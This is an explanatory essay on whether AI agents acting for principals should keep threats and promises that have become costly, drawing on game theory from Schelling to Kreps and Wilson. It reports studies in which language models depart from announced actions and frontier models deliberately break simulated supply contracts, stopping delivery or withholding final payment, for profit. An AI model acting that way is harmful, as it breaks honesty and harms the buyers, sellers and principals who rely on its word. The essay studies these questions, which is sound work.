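# When an AI agent should keep a commitment that has become costly

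## The problem: a commitment that no longer pays

A commitment is a threat or a promise that an agent has announced and that others may act on. Economists have studied commitments since the 1950s, beginning with those made by house buyers, trade unions and governments, and found that much of the difficulty comes from timing. An agent first decides whether to make a commitment and later decides whether to honour it. By then the commitment may have become more burdensome, or the announcement may have failed to have its effect, and the agent may lose more than it gains by following through.

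AI agents now face the same difficulty. An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that sends offers, places orders or deals with customers on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Trade reporting such as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate with suppliers and close deals, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. These agents often announce what they will do before they do it, but some announcements are more reliable than others. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of test scenarios. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models treat announcements as binding, while others treat them as cheap talk, meaning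 announcements they can make and break without penalty.

### Threats and promises

A threat is an announcement that the agent will impose a cost on someone unless they comply. A promise is an announcement that the agent will do something the other party wants and is entitled to count on. An agent carries out a threat or keeps a promise, and it backs down when it does neither. Its credibility is how likely others think it is to follow through. (So credibility depends on other people's beliefs, and an agent that fully means what it announces may still have very little.)

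In everyday usage, "threat" includes announcements of acts that the speaker would want to perform anyway, as when a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, suggested calling these "warnings" and kept "threat" for an act that the speaker would plainly prefer not to perform if it came to that. Only threats in this narrower sense raise a puzzle about following through.

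Schelling found promises harder to define than threats. He suggested that a promise is perhaps a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses. A buyer, for example, can release a supplier from its promise. Threats can't work this way, because the target would always release the person making the threat.

### Two worked cases

In the supply promise, a seller's agent agrees to supply goods at a price of 10. The buyer values the goods at 15 and the seller expects them to cost 6, so the deal should bring the seller 4 and the buyer 5. If the cost then rises to 13, the seller loses 3 by keeping the promise, and if it rises to 18, the seller loses 8. If the agent backs out before any money changes hands, the seller ends up with 0, leaving aside damages and lost goodwill. At a cost of 13, delivery still leaves the two parties 2 better off in total, because the goods are worth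 more to the buyer than they cost to supply, but at 18 it leaves them 3 worse off.

In the suspension threat, a seller's agent says it will suspend service to customers who pay late. The seller gets 10 from a customer who pays on time. If a customer pays late, the seller gets 6 by tolerating it and 3 by suspending service. Once a customer is late, the seller therefore gets 3 less by carrying out the threat than by tolerating the lateness.

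| Case | What happens | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supply promise | Delivers at the expected cost of 6 | 4 |
| | Delivers at a cost of 13 | −3 |
| | Delivers at a cost of 18 | −8 |
| | Backs down | 0 |
| Suspension threat | Customer pays on time | 10 |
| | Customer pays late, seller backs down | 6 |
| | Customer pays late, seller suspends service | 3 |

Suppose the seller knew from the start that there was a one in ten chance of its costs rising to 13. Promising still made sense, even if the seller would always keep its promise. It would gain 4 in nine deals out of ten and lose 3 in the other, an average gain of 3.3 per deal, compared with nothing if there is no deal. (If costs could rise to 18 instead of 13, the average would be 2.8.) But once costs have risen to 13, keeping the promise means losing 3, regardless of the average.

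The threat to suspend late customers has the same structure. Suppose that without the threat, every customer pays late and the seller gets 6 from each. With it, nine in ten pay on time and the seller gets 10 from each of them. If the seller suspends the tenth customer, it gets 3 from that customer and averages 9.3 overall. But once that customer is already late, the seller would get 6 from them by tolerating the delay.

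On these figures, a seller who announced a commitment and then backed down would average 9.6 on the threat and 3.6 on the promise, more than by following through in either case. This works only while nobody expects it. Customers who expect the seller to tolerate lateness pay late, and the average falls back to 6. A buyer who expects the supplier to walk away when costs rise may go elsewhere or offer less. An agent gains from a commitment because of what other people do when they believe it, and their belief depends partly on what they expect the agent to want to do later.

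Schelling observed that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. If the threat of suspension works, the customer pays on time and the seller has nothing to carry out. If the supply promise works, the buyer places the order and turns other suppliers away, and the seller still has to deliver. So an agent faces the question of carrying out a threat only after the threat has failed. Suspending the late customer cannot undo the late payment, whereas delivering the goods does give the buyer what they bargained for.

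### Binding oneself

Announcements alone often persuade no one. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when they do, using the example of a firm that wants to put an able worker in a demanding job and a less able one in an undemanding job. If the worker would also prefer the job that matches her ability, she tells the firm how able she is, and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability in either case, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

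Like the worker who wants the better-paid job regardless, the seller in the suspension case wants customers to believe that it will suspend late payers, whether or not it will. A supplier that wants the order has a similar reason to promise delivery. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than this reasoning implies, so a bare announcement may be worth something in practice, but it is a weak basis for trust when breaking it is profitable.

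The classic remedy, from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is to change one's own situation, visibly and irreversibly, so that following through becomes the better choice. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Refusing to go higher won't convince a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see this and must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making some of his own options worse. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled having this idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

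The same arithmetic applies to the suspension threat. If the seller arranges to forfeit 4 each time it tolerates a late payment, it gets 6 − 4 = 2 from tolerance and 3 from suspension. It will therefore suspend, and customers who know about the forfeit have a reason to pay on time. With a forfeit of 2, the seller would still get more from tolerance, 4 rather than 3. Customers could work that out too, so the seller would only lose money by the arrangement. For the supply promise, the penalty for not delivering has to exceed 3 if the cost is 13, and 8 if the cost is 18. With a penalty of 5, which is what the buyer loses when the goods don't come, the seller would deliver at a cost of 13 but not at 18.

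Such devices can fail. Schelling pointed out that in the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party would gain by accepting, because it collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The seller also has to know about the commitment, or the buyer gives up flexibility and gains nothing.

In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house, and the board cannot meet again for several months. The agent can't offer more, and if the seller knows this and has not already committed to a higher price, the agent gets the house for $16,000. An AI agent with fixed instructions could be in the same position if the other side can check the instructions and the principal can't quietly rewrite them during the negotiation.

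The ability to make a binding promise is useful to the person who makes it. Schelling noted that textbooks count being sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow. He also gives the example of a kidnapper and a prisoner who both want the prisoner released. Both would be glad if the prisoner could commit himself to silence, but he may have no way to do it.

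Threats, unlike promises, have an awkward stage after they have failed but before the agent has carried them out. Schelling argued that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, because its purpose has gone and the only remaining reason to act is the commitment itself. The seller would rather have 6 than 3, and the customer would rather keep the service. But if customers can see in advance that the seller has left itself a way out, they will discount the threat. For maximum credibility, Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat.

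Economists use the term time inconsistency for a plan that is best at the outset but stops being best once other people have acted on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that picks the best policy at each date, given the current situation, can get worse results than one that follows a fixed rule. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. People wouldn't build there if they knew the government would never protect the houses. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to put up dams and levees, so they build, and the government then protects them. A promise of patent protection raises the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker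 takes the entire future into account, but nothing makes it consider how expectations of its choice affected what people did earlier.

### Four views of what the agent should do

An agent or its principal can adopt self-binding or fixed rules in advance. These don't settle what the agent should do when a costly commitment falls due and the agent can still choose whether to keep it. This question has four main answers.

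1. The agent should drop the commitment when it stops paying, which means comparing what following through and backing down will each bring from now on and taking the better.
2. The agent should keep the commitment when others are watching and would make it pay more for backing down, in penalties or lost reputation, than it would save.
3. The agent should keep the commitment if a policy of keeping it was worth having when the agent adopted it, even though this particular instance loses.
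4. The agent should keep its promises, because the other party is entitled to count on them, and should feel free to back down from its threats, because nobody is entitled to have a threat carried out.

Part of this disagreement is about what rationality and honesty require, which no experiment will settle, but much of it depends on facts. One is whether audiences punish an agent for backing down. If they don't, an agent that cares only about how observers react has no reason to suspend the late customer, and it will tolerate lateness exactly as an agent that counts only future gains would. Another is whether opponents pay attention to public threats and past conduct at all, or look mainly at what the other side stands to gain and lose in the current case.

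With AI agents, it also matters whether they keep their word in practice, and whether a program can have a reputation when its principal can replace or reconfigure it overnight. The case for keeping a commitment for the sake of the policy depends heavily on whether outsiders can tell an agent that follows such a policy from one that is bluffing. If customers can't tell the difference, a seller that suspends late payers gets 3 from each suspension without the on-time payments that were supposed to make up for it. Another consideration is how often a threat that the agent cannot withdraw will fail, or be carried out by mistake against a customer who did pay. Anyone who thinks that promises are binding but threats are not also has to ask what a principal loses when its agent's threats carry little weight. In the suspension case, that could be as much as 4 per customer, the difference between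 10 and 6.

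## First view: drop the commitment when it stops paying

On the first view, an agent should decide afresh each time, so a seller with a late customer should choose tolerance, which gets it 6, over suspension, which gets it 3. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, call the postulate behind this view "forget the bygones".

On this view, the agent counts every future consequence of backing down, including lost customers, lawsuits and forfeited deposits. It ignores only the fact that it made the announcement. A seller that has arranged a large enough penalty for tolerating late payments will therefore suspend customers who pay late. Anyone who rejects the view has to accept that the agent will sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse from then on, with everything taken into account. A principal watching the account at that moment would tell the agent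 to back down and take the 6.

### What the customer can foresee

But other people can work this out too. Game theorists model their reasoning by backward induction, which starts from the last decision, finds the best choice there, and then moves back one step at a time, treating the later choices as known. In the suspension case, the seller decides last and prefers 6 to 3, so it will tolerate lateness. The customer can therefore pay late without losing service. If they would rather keep their money for longer, they pay late and the threat fails.

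In another pair of plans that looks stable, the customer pays on time and the seller plans to suspend anyone who doesn't. Neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone, since a customer who paid late would lose the service and the seller never has to suspend anyone. This pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. The German economist Reinhard Selten thought some Nash equilibria were unreasonable, and in 1965, as Econlib recounts, he introduced a stricter test called subgame perfection. Each player's plan must be the best available from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. The plan to suspend fails this test because suspending is the worse choice for the seller once a customer is late.

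### Twenty markets

An obvious reply is that the seller has many customers, and suspending the first will teach the rest. Selten examined this kind of reply in 1978 with an example now called the chain-store paradox. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) sets it out in full. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, after seeing everything that happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, the chain gets 5 and the competitor gets 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can accept it, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them both 0. The chain wants all 20 competitors to expect a price war.

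In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market and earns 2 rather than fighting and earning 0. The last competitor knows this and enters, whatever happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't keep anyone out of the twentieth, and the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same argument applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 40. The chain would have earned 100 if its threat had kept everyone out.

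Dilmé and Kolb (2026) note in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* that this is the only subgame-perfect result for any finite number of towns, regardless of what has happened so far. The twentieth competitor enters even after watching 19 price wars. Selten found that implausible because he expected competitors who had seen several fights to adjust their behaviour.

Selten accepted the logic of the induction, but in a passage that Kaneko and Ishikawa quote, he wrote that in the chain's place he would follow the deterrence theory and fight early entrants to frighten off later ones. He had the impression that mathematically trained people saw that the induction was valid but would "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) quotes his reason for calling the result a paradox, which was that an inescapable argument had failed to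 make deterrence any less plausible. He thought this happened because human rationality is limited, and people who understand the logical solution to a problem don't necessarily act on it.

The arithmetic partly supports his instinct. Trockel supposes that the chain fights the first seven entrants and that the next nine competitors then stay out. By that point it has earned 45, already more than 40, with four towns still to come. The suspension threat gives a similar result. A seller that tolerates 20 late customers in a row gets 120. If it suspends the first eleven and the other nine then pay on time, it gets 33 + 90 = 123. The seller would therefore earn slightly more even if eleven customers disbelieved its threat, yet under backward induction it tolerates the first late payment.

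The philosopher Jon Elster thought the induction undermined itself, because it requires the players to imagine that they have reached the last round, which they would never reach if they were as rational as the induction assumes. *Opinion 70*, an essay by a mathematician, quotes this objection to reject it. The mathematician seems to be right about the proof, since one can reason about a situation without expecting it to arise. But Elster's objection matters for anyone using the induction to predict behaviour. A competitor that has watched a chain fight seven price wars, none of which should have happened according to the induction, has to decide whether the chain made seven mistakes or is not the kind of chain the induction assumes. The second seems much more likely.

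One remedy keeps the backward reasoning and drops the certainty. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players should put probabilities on what others will do later, as they would in any decision under uncertainty. For the seller, suspending a late customer costs 3, and each later customer who pays on time as a result brings in an extra 4. If n customers are still to come, and the suspension raises each one's chance of paying on time by p, suspending is worthwhile when 4np is greater than 3. With one customer left, p would have to exceed 75 percentage points, but with ten left, 7.5 points would be enough. An agent that decides afresh each time could therefore suspend early customers and tolerate the last. (Whether customers really would react like this is the main question for the second view, whose best-known model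 has them suspect that the seller is a type that always carries out its threats.)

Language models don't reliably behave as backward induction predicts either. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Backward induction predicts defection from the first round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, compared with the 10 to 20% typical of people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then never in round ten, so it responded to the final round without following the argument back to the start. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time throughout, as the theory predicts,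 though Affonso's interpretation is that the model treated each round separately. An agent that expects its counterparts to reason all the way back will often misjudge them.

### Keep the promise or pay for the loss

Under efficient breach, a version of the first view from contract law and economics, an agent may drop a promise that has become too costly, as long as it compensates the other party for the loss. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, traces the idea to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that a contractual duty means "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Robert Birmingham turned this into an economic recommendation in 1970, and Richard Posner made it famous two years later. They had in mind expectation damages, the sum that leaves the buyer as well off as delivery would have done.

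In the supply promise, non-delivery costs the buyer 5, so the agent delivers or pays 5, whichever is cheaper.

| Seller's cost | Seller gets if it delivers | Seller gets if it pays | Agent's choice | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | −5 | Deliver | 5 |
| 13 | −3 | −5 | Deliver | 5 |
| 18 | −8 | −5 | Pay | 5 |

The agent switches from delivering to paying at a cost of 15, which is exactly what the goods are worth to the buyer. If the price is p, the cost c and the buyer's value v, delivery gives the seller p − c and paying gives it p − v, so delivery is better whenever c is below v, whatever the price. The agent considers only its own payoff, but that payoff now includes the buyer's loss, so it delivers exactly when delivery leaves the two of them better off in total. An agent that could walk away without paying would refuse to deliver at a cost of 13 and waste a joint gain of 2.

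The rule also applies when a better offer arrives. Suppose the seller's cost is still 6 but it has only one batch, and a third party offers 17 for it. Selling to the third party and compensating the buyer earns 17 − 6 − 5 = 6, more than the 4 from keeping the promise. An offer of 14 would earn only 3, so the agent would turn it down. Klass discusses a similar case and points out that only an offer above the buyer's valuation shows that the third party has a better use for the goods.

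Both parties may prefer this arrangement from the start. If there is a one in ten chance that costs rise to 18, a seller that always delivers averages 2.8 per deal. With the option of paying instead of delivering, it averages 3.1, and the buyer gets 5 either way. The seller could pass on some of the extra 0.3 as a lower price.

### Where the view runs into trouble

An agent that drops promises without compensating anyone does worse once people know it does this. Suppose costs have a one in ten chance of rising to 13, and the buyer knows that the agent will then walk away. The buyer's average gain falls from 5 to 4.5. If a rival supplier reliably delivers at 10, the agent loses the order unless it cuts its price to about 9.44. At that price the agent averages 3.1, less than the 3.3 it would have made by charging 10 and always delivering. A buyer that would also lose money on preparations would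 want a bigger discount or go to the rival.

Current AI agents do drop commitments that stop paying, and doing so can raise their profits in the short run. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) told three frontier models to maximise their own utility while carrying out simulated supply contracts over eleven weeks. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90% of games against partners that kept to it. GPT-5.6-Sol, playing the customer, typically withheld the last payment once it had all the goods. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 averaged a profit of 53.9, compared with 49.0 for a benchmark program that kept its contracts as long as the customer did.

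But these tests used ready-made contracts, so no customer could refuse to deal with a supplier that was likely to default. The extra profit is therefore what an agent gains by backing down once it has the deal, without subtracting any lost business. Sajja and Zimmermann note that committing to compliance can be rational because it makes others willing to sign. When they told the models not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though the models also earned less.

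Paying compensation would solve much of this problem if everyone knew the size of the loss. Usually they don't, and the party that has to pay gains from a low estimate. Suppose delivery would cost 13 and the seller's agent puts the buyer's loss at 2 instead of 5. The agent will pay 2 when it should have delivered, leaving the buyer 3 worse off. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, tentatively endorsed efficient breach but warned, as Klass reports, that courts often can't measure value with the certainty the theory requires and that the theory ignores the cost of disputes. That cost matters most when the sums are small, which could be a serious problem for agents that handle thousands of minor orders. Even if the agent estimates the loss correctly at 5, it will pay only 2.5 on average if buyers manage to collect half the time, so it will still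 walk away when delivery costs 13.

*Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network*, a 2013 paper on software agents, recommends fixing the penalty in advance, so that agents can work out when to honour their commitments. This avoids arguments about the amount, but the amount can go out of date. Suppose the parties agree on 5 and the buyer then spends 2 on preparations that are useless without the goods. Its loss is now 7. At a cost of 16, the agent will pay 5 rather than lose 6 by delivering, although delivery would have been better for the two of them together. Klass writes that few economically minded scholars would still defend the simple theory, although later work leaves room for efficient breach in a more qualified form. (Many critics also object that a broken promise is still a wrong when the promisor pays for it.)

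Compensation does not help with threats. When the seller tolerates a late payment, the customer keeps the service and is better off than if the seller had carried out the threat, so there is no loss to compensate. An agent told to carry out its threats or pay for the other party's loss would therefore back down every time and pay nothing, and customers who foresaw this would pay late.

The seller can still arrange to forfeit money to a third party, as in Schelling's house example, but that payment is a penalty, and nobody's loss determines how large it should be. Without such an arrangement, or enough future customers who will learn from a suspension, an agent that follows the first view would do better to announce only what it will still want to do when the time comes. For example, it could announce a late fee that is worth collecting.

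## Second view: keep it because others are watching

On the second view, a seller with a late customer should consider who else will find out if it backs down. Suspending service brings in 3 less than tolerating the lateness, but backing down could lose the seller more than 3 once other people react. Like the first view, the second counts only what happens from now on, but its supporters expect other people's reactions to be large, often large enough to justify keeping commitments that look like losses when taken one at a time.

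### Punishment and inference

The people an agent answers to may punish it for making a commitment and then backing down. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. A government's audience might be its voters or rival ministers. A seller's agent answers to its principal, who could reduce the agent's authority or replace it. Separately, the people the agent deals with later may treat it differently because of its reputation, which is what they infer from its past actions.

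Backing down in public often leads the principal to punish the agent and customers to expect leniency, so the two reactions are easy to confuse. If the agent lets a late payment go and only the principal finds out, the principal may punish the agent, but customers learn nothing. If the principal approved the leniency and customers hear about it, the agent faces no audience cost, but later customers may still pay late.

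Audience costs and reputations also work under different conditions. An audience cost can support a threat in a single dealing, because it changes what the agent gets from backing down in that dealing, while a reputation matters only if there are later dealings. An agent incurs an audience cost when it goes back on something it announced, but a chain store that starts a price war with every new competitor will get a reputation for it without announcing anything.

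### How a leader gets locked in

Much of the work on audience costs starts from a 1994 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which models a crisis as a contest of endurance. Two states want the same prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, which here means holding out while the public confrontation continues.

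Özyurt's *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (2014) restates the payoffs simply. If either side attacks, both bear the cost of war. If one side backs down, the other gets the prize, and the side that backed down incurs an audience cost that has been growing since the crisis began. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each side and the cost of war is 6 for each. State A has a demanding public, so its audience cost rises by 2 a week, while state B's rises by 1.

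| Week | A's cost of backing down | B's cost of backing down | Cost of war to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In week 1, A would rather back down and lose 2 than fight and lose 6. By week 3 the two losses are equal, and after that A prefers to fight and is locked in. A state with war cost w and an audience cost that rises at rate c reaches this point at time w/c. B doesn't reach it until week 6.

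If both sides know all this, B can see that A will never back down after week 3. B would then lose 3 by giving up or 6 by fighting a war. B loses nothing by giving up at the start, so it does, and A takes the prize without a fight. A wins only because its own public would punish it more heavily, much as Schelling's house buyer gained from making a bet he could lose.

Crises don't usually end so quickly. In Fearon's model, each leader knows their own cost of war but only the range of possible costs for the other side. Leaders with a very high cost of war tend to back down before the audience cost builds up, so the longer an opponent holds out, the more likely it is that they would fight. Each side gradually learns whether the other prefers war to backing down, and therefore whether attacking makes sense. A private message couldn't convey this, because a bluffing leader would send the same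 one.

Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Once a crisis has begun, observable differences in military strength or in how much each side has at stake have no direct effect on which side backs down. Leaders can take those differences into account before they enter a crisis. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

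Özyurt's version explains the first result. Some leaders in it never back down, and the rest, whom Özyurt calls flexible, can imitate them for a while. A flexible leader who waits a little longer wins the prize if the other side gives up in the meantime and otherwise faces a slightly higher audience cost. The leader is willing to either wait or quit only if the expected gain from waiting equals the expected increase in audience cost. If the prize is v and the leader's audience cost rises at rate c, this happens when the opponent gives up at a rate of c/(v + ct) at time t. B's rate of giving up therefore depends on A's audience cost. It starts at 2/10, or 20% a week, while A's starts at 10%. By week 3, the rates have fallen to 12.5% and 7.7%, so a leader who is going to retreat will probably do it early.

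A stronger audience can also be a disadvantage. B gives up at a higher rate than A, so if B is still holding out after two weeks, A has more reason to suspect that B is stubborn, meaning that it will never back down. B therefore builds a reputation for stubbornness faster. Suppose each side initially sees a 10% chance that the other is stubborn. On Özyurt's formulas, B then gives up immediately 84% of the time and A never does. If that chance is 70%, B never gives up immediately, while A does so 15% of the time. The advantage shifts from A to B when the odds that a side is stubborn exceed v/w, which is 10/6 here, or a 62.5% chance. So a penalty that grows quickly may not be worth taking on when both sides already look stubborn.

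A fixed penalty is enough to make the agent carry out the suspension threat. If the agent loses more than 3 to the principal each time it tolerates a late payment, suspension becomes the better choice, as it would with a forfeit to a third party. A growing penalty would work more like Fearon's crisis. If every public reminder to a late customer adds 1 to the penalty for giving in, the agent still gains by backing down after the first reminder, but not after the third.

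But it isn't obvious why the principal would punish the agent. Once the customer is late, the principal also prefers 6 to 3, and punishing an agent for earning the larger sum looks like another threat that no longer pays. Özyurt collects several explanations from the literature on governments. Voters may see backing down as a sign of incompetence, they may feel that the leader has violated the nation's honour, or they may mind that the leader's words now carry less weight abroad. The explanations based on incompetence and lost credibility concern the future, so they depend on inference after all. Honour is different, because people who are angry enough will punish even when it gains them nothing. A principal that only wants money may have to sign a contract with a third party to make the penalty believable. (How often real audiences punish leaders for backing down is disputed.)

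### Tying hands and sinking costs

An audience cost is one way of tying hands, which means creating a penalty for backing down later so that others believe the commitment now. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared this with sinking costs, where a leader pays up front for something like mobilising troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits the comparison with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars of international relations had often confused.

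Tying hands changes what the agent will want to do, but a pure sunk cost doesn't, because the money is gone whatever the agent decides. Slantchev (2005) explains in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a sunk cost's only function is to convey information. Suppose the seller in the suspension case spends 5 publicising its strict payment terms to a customer. Tolerating a late payment would now leave it with 1 and suspending would leave it with −2. Tolerating is still better by 3, so the seller would still do it.

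The spending can still persuade customers if they might be facing another kind of seller, one so short of cash that a late payment is worth only 1 to it. This seller really would suspend, since suspending gets it 3. If customers take the spending as a sign that it is short of cash and pay on time, it ends up with 10 − 5 = 5, more than the 3 from suspending. The ordinary seller would also end up with 5 by spending, but it gets 6 by saving its money and tolerating lateness. So only the cash-short seller spends, and customers are right to believe it. If the publicity had cost only 3, the ordinary seller would have spent too, getting 7 instead of 6, and customers would have learned nothing from the spending.

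A seller can do better by tying its hands. If it arranges a penalty of more than 3 for tolerating lateness and the customer then pays on time, it gets the full 10, because it pays the penalty only if it backs down. In Fearon's models, leaders likewise do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Similarly, if a customer pays late anyway, an ordinary seller that has tied its hands must suspend and gets 3, whereas one that had only spent money could still back down.

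Fearon also found that leaders in these models never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never create or incur the costs and then fail to respond to a challenge. He found this puzzling, since the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models doesn't seem to apply in every real case.

Slantchev answers that many military measures both cost money whatever happens and make fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Mobilising troops, for example, is expensive even if no war follows, but it improves the chances of winning. In Slantchev's model, some bluffing then survives even though everyone reasons correctly. The seller could do something similar by spending 1 to line up a replacement for a late customer. If suspension then brings in 7 instead of 3, the seller gets 6 from suspending and 5 from tolerating, after paying for the preparation, so its threat is credible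 even without an audience.

A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the distinction to AI developers and governments. A public commitment to test AI models ties hands, while a large investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost. Some evidence suggests that decision makers understand both kinds of signal. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment in which either kind affected how resolved members of the Israeli parliament thought a leader was.

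### What later dealings are worth

Reputation can support a threat without any penalty from the principal, provided that the future is worth enough. Let C be what the agent loses now by carrying out a threat instead of backing down, and let G be what it gains in each later dealing if people still believe its threats. Let d be the weight it puts on the next dealing compared with the present one, so that the dealing after that has weight d², and so on. The weight is below 1 because later money is worth less and because there may be no next dealing. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile if

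C ≤ G(d + d² + d³ + …) = G × d/(1 − d).

For the suspension threat, C is 3 and G is 4. The condition becomes 3(1 − d) ≤ 4d, so d must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. That is not very demanding, since at d = 3/7 the later dealings together count for only three quarters as much as the present one. At d = 0.9, the seller would be giving up 3 to protect 36.

The same condition applies to promises. If the supplier's costs rise to 13, keeping the promise costs it 3. Suppose buyers never deal again with a supplier that has broken a promise to any of them, and each later dealing is worth 3.3 on average to a supplier that always delivers. Then d must be at least 0.48 for keeping the promise to be worthwhile. If costs can rise to 18 instead, keeping the promise can cost the supplier 8, while later dealings are worth only 2.8 each, so d must be at least 0.74.

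These thresholds depend on people having long memories. If customers held a tolerated late payment against the seller in only one further dealing, the gain from suspending would be 4d, and suspending would be worthwhile only if d were at least 3/4.

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) give an equivalent condition for a chain store that faces an endless series of possible competitors. Competitors stay out as long as the chain has fought everyone who entered, and they all enter once it has shared a market. When the condition holds, neither side can ever gain by departing from this pattern. But they also show that a pattern in which the chain never fights and every competitor enters is equally stable. There are infinitely many other stable patterns, including some in which the chain fights everywhere except in, say, every fiftieth town. So even a seller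 with d well above 3/7 could suspend a customer, lose 3 and find that the next customer pays late anyway, because nobody took the suspension as a sign of what the seller would do next.

Expecting a long relationship can also make an agreement harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that states that expect to deal with each other for years have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will have to live with those terms for longer. A supplier and a buyer negotiating a long contract could face the same problem.

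### How a one per cent doubt can deter

The repeated-dealing condition works only if nobody knows which dealing will be the last. With 20 towns and a known end, Selten's backward induction still applies, and the chain store shares every market. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that this result depends heavily on the competitors being completely certain about the chain's motives.

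In the model, a competitor gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the chain shares the market, and b − 1 if it enters and the chain fights, where b is between 0 and 1. If the competitor expects a fight with probability q, entering is worth b − q on average, so it stays out when q is greater than b. An ordinary chain loses money by fighting in any single market. But competitors think there is a small probability p that the chain is a committed type, which prefers fighting to sharing and always fights.

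In the last market, an ordinary chain shares, so only the committed type would fight, and the competitor stays out if p is above b. With two markets left, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight if that might keep the last competitor out. When p is below b, an ordinary chain can't achieve this by always fighting, because the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. Instead, it fights just often enough that a fight raises the last competitor's estimate from p to b, where that competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes's rule, the new estimate is p divided by the overall probability of a fight, so that probability must be p/b. The second-to-last competitor therefore stays out if p/b is above b, which means p is above b².

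Each extra market multiplies the threshold by b, so with n markets left, the competitor stays out if bⁿ is below p. At b = 0.5 and p = 0.01, this takes seven markets, since 0.5⁶ is about 0.016 and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. If competitors see only a one in a thousand chance that the chain is the committed type, it takes ten. The number depends heavily on how tempting entry is. If competitors would enter unless they saw a 90% chance of a fight (b = 0.9), a 1% chance that the chain is the committed type would deter them only with 44 or more markets left.

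The payoffs in Selten's example correspond to b = 0.5. If competitors initially see a 1% chance that the chain is committed to fighting, the first 14 of the 20 stay out, and the chain doesn't have to fight them. The fifteenth enters because the probability of a price war has fallen to 32%. An ordinary chain fights this competitor about 31% of the time. If it fights, competitors raise their estimate that it is committed from 1% to about 3%. Once it shares a market, they know it is ordinary and all the rest enter. On average, an ordinary chain earns 82 over the 20 towns, about twice what it gets under Selten's induction.

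That seems a much better account of how people behave than the original induction. It also removes most of the ambiguity that Milgrom and Roberts found in the endless version. Kreps and Wilson show that their model has essentially one outcome, as long as competitors never treat a fight as a sign of weakness. But if there is no doubt, because p is exactly zero and everyone knows it, competitors won't be deterred, however many markets there are.

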